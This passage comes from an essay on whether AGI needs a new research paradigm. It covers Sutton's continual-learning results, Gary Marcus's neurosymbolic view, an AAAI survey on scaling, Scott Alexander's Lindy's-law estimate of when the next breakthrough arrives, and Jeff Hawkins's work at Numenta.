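In a 2024 study, Sutton and his colleagues showed that a standard network can gradually lose its ability to learn, which is one reason continual learning is difficult. They gave the network 2,000 tasks in succession, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one test its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about what a network with no middle layers achieves. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline, though nobody has yet used this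 remedy to build a rival to language models. AI companies have meanwhile adopted part of what Sutton recommends by training models through trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols, so that a system can store explicit facts and rules and retrieve them reliably. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the chance that the field needs a fundamental change of approach at 90 per cent, and the chance that symbols will be part of the answer at 80 per cent. Scott Alexander, whom he was debating, had put them at 60 and 34 per cent.

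Marcus can point to AlphaGeometry, a 2024 DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. A neural network suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, and a symbolic program deduced what followed from them. But the models that earned gold-medal scores in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language without a separate deduction program, so the hybrid was a good early method that turned out to be unnecessary. Language models now also write and run programs to do calculations, which Marcus could fairly count in his favour. He anticipated this difficulty of assigning credit, noting that both sides could claim victory if the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc.

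Marcus and LeCun agree that scaling alone probably won't be enough, despite their frequent public disputes. The critics agree much less about what to do instead, so someone who accepts their criticism still doesn't know which idea to pursue.

### How many researchers agree

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them from universities, for a report its presidential panel published in March 2025. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

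This is good evidence that doubts about scaling are common among academics, but people chose whether to respond, and the wording was ambiguous. Training models to reason by trial and error had been in commercial use for only a few months when the report appeared, so some respondents may have counted it as a current approach and others as new. Someone who expects AGI to need one modest addition to language models could give the same answer as someone who wants to start again. Researchers have also often underestimated what the next few years of scaling would achieve.

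### Do the laboratories already search widely?

Defenders of the big companies reply that these companies already look for alternatives and adopt whatever works, because any company that ignored a much better method would risk losing to a competitor that used it. Google published the transformer and the capsule network. Meta employed LeCun for twelve years while he criticised the approach behind its language models. Google and OpenAI were building language models on the transformer within about eighteen months of its publication. OpenAI showed the value of reasoning training in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

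The reply works best for ideas that quickly improve an existing system. Competition gives a company much less reason to spend ten years on something that does worse than its current products, and neural networks needed that kind of long-term support before 2012. John Carmack has complained that the leading laboratories hire from the same pool. Companies whose researchers have the same training and use the same chips may all dismiss the same idea.

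In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander expects the laboratories to have proposals for new approaches "already lying around", which they would try within months if scaling stopped working. He gives no examples of these proposals. He also says the laboratories won't risk pursuing them while scaling still works. If so, the critics are right that the laboratories now neglect alternatives, though perhaps only briefly.

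### Alexander's nine years

Alexander wrote the essay in May 2026 to answer people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach. He argued that new paradigms may not take long to arrive. The transformer was nine years old, so he estimated that a discovery of equal importance would take another nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three.

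He was using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The reasoning assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two discoveries, which gives a 25 per cent chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. In that case the nine years so far are at least three-quarters of it, so at most three years remain. In general, after waiting t years, the chance that the wait ends within another r years is r/(t + r).

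Alexander gives the first two rows of this table. The other two follow from the same formula.

| Chance that the discovery has arrived | As big as the transformer (9 years ago) | As big as deep learning (16 years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander calls the rule a "useful upper bound" because he thinks more researchers, and eventually AI, will speed up progress. But the rule gives a one in four chance that nobody makes a discovery like the transformer for at least 27 years. The number of researchers has grown enormously since 2017, yet they haven't made another such discovery, which is some evidence that adding people doesn't shorten the wait much.

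The answer also depends heavily on when someone applies the rule. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89 per cent chance of an equally important discovery by 2026, and by Alexander's own account none came. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, a landmark on his list, it would have given about a 2 per cent chance of another landmark within a year, yet he dates modern deep learning to 2010. A rule for random moments will sometimes fail like this, but nobody knows whether 2026 is a typical moment.

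AGI may also need more than one new idea. If it needs two, and researchers look for them independently at the same time, the chance of finding both within three years is about 6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single idea. The median wait rises from 9 years to about 22.

Alexander expects companies to put a new idea to use quickly, because they spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres now exist. This assumes that the new idea will run well on the chips in those data centres. Hooker's argument suggests that a very different idea might not, in which case much of the delay would return. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't put AGI in the distant future, but his dates are little more than guesses.

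### Jeff Hawkins and Numenta

Some outsiders have had both a complete theory and the money to build it. Jeff Hawkins became known for the PalmPilot, a successful handheld computer of the 1990s. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that every part of the cortex works the same way, by remembering sequences and predicting what comes next. He thought engineers could build useful prototypes within a few years, and hoped that intelligent machines would be one of the hottest areas of technology within ten.

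He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to turn the theory into software. Its method, hierarchical temporal memory, imitated layers of cortical cells, only a few of which are active at once. It learned continuously from a stream of data, as Sutton wants machines to do. Numenta's main product, Grok, monitored computer servers and warned customers when something looked unusual. The method did well on Numenta's own test of such warnings. In a comparison that Numenta's researchers published in 2016, it predicted demand for New York taxis about as accurately as an LSTM, a design from the 1990s.

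Intelligent machines did become one of the hottest areas of technology within ten years, but they used deep learning. Numenta licensed Grok to another company in 2015, and by 2023 Numenta was selling software that made transformers run faster on ordinary processors. Hawkins's newer theory is that thousands of small units of cortex each learn models of whole objects and vote on what they sense. A non-profit project is now based on this theory. After very little training, its software can recognise 77 household objects in simulation by moving a sensor over them. That may prove useful for robots, but it is a long way from general intelligence.

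Hawkins was right about prediction in one sense, since language models also learn by predicting what comes next. But the principle was too general to show which system to build, and the systems that succeeded didn't need the cortical details he added. He could argue that his approach lost the hardware lottery, because current chips gain little from leaving most units inactive. That would explain slow training on large problems better than it explains why his system only matched an LSTM on taxi data.

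### Critics and builders

Outsiders have a better record as critics than as builders. Hubert Dreyfus correctly saw that early programs were not steps towards general intelligence, and John Pierce of Bell Labs was right to doubt Minsky's confidence. A critic needs to find only one thing a system can't do, whereas a builder has to get every important part right, including the parts the theory leaves out.

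People from other fields have still contributed a great deal by bringing a single idea rather than a complete theory of intelligence. Rosenblatt and Rumelhart were psychologists. John Hopfield, a physicist, helped to revive neural networks in 1982 with a mathematical model of memory. Their ideas were specific enough for other people to test and improve, and they became part of the field once they had built something. No one seems yet to have arrived with a complete theory and used it to build a system that outperformed the field's own. Hawkins tried for twenty years, with money and a plausible theory, and did not succeed.
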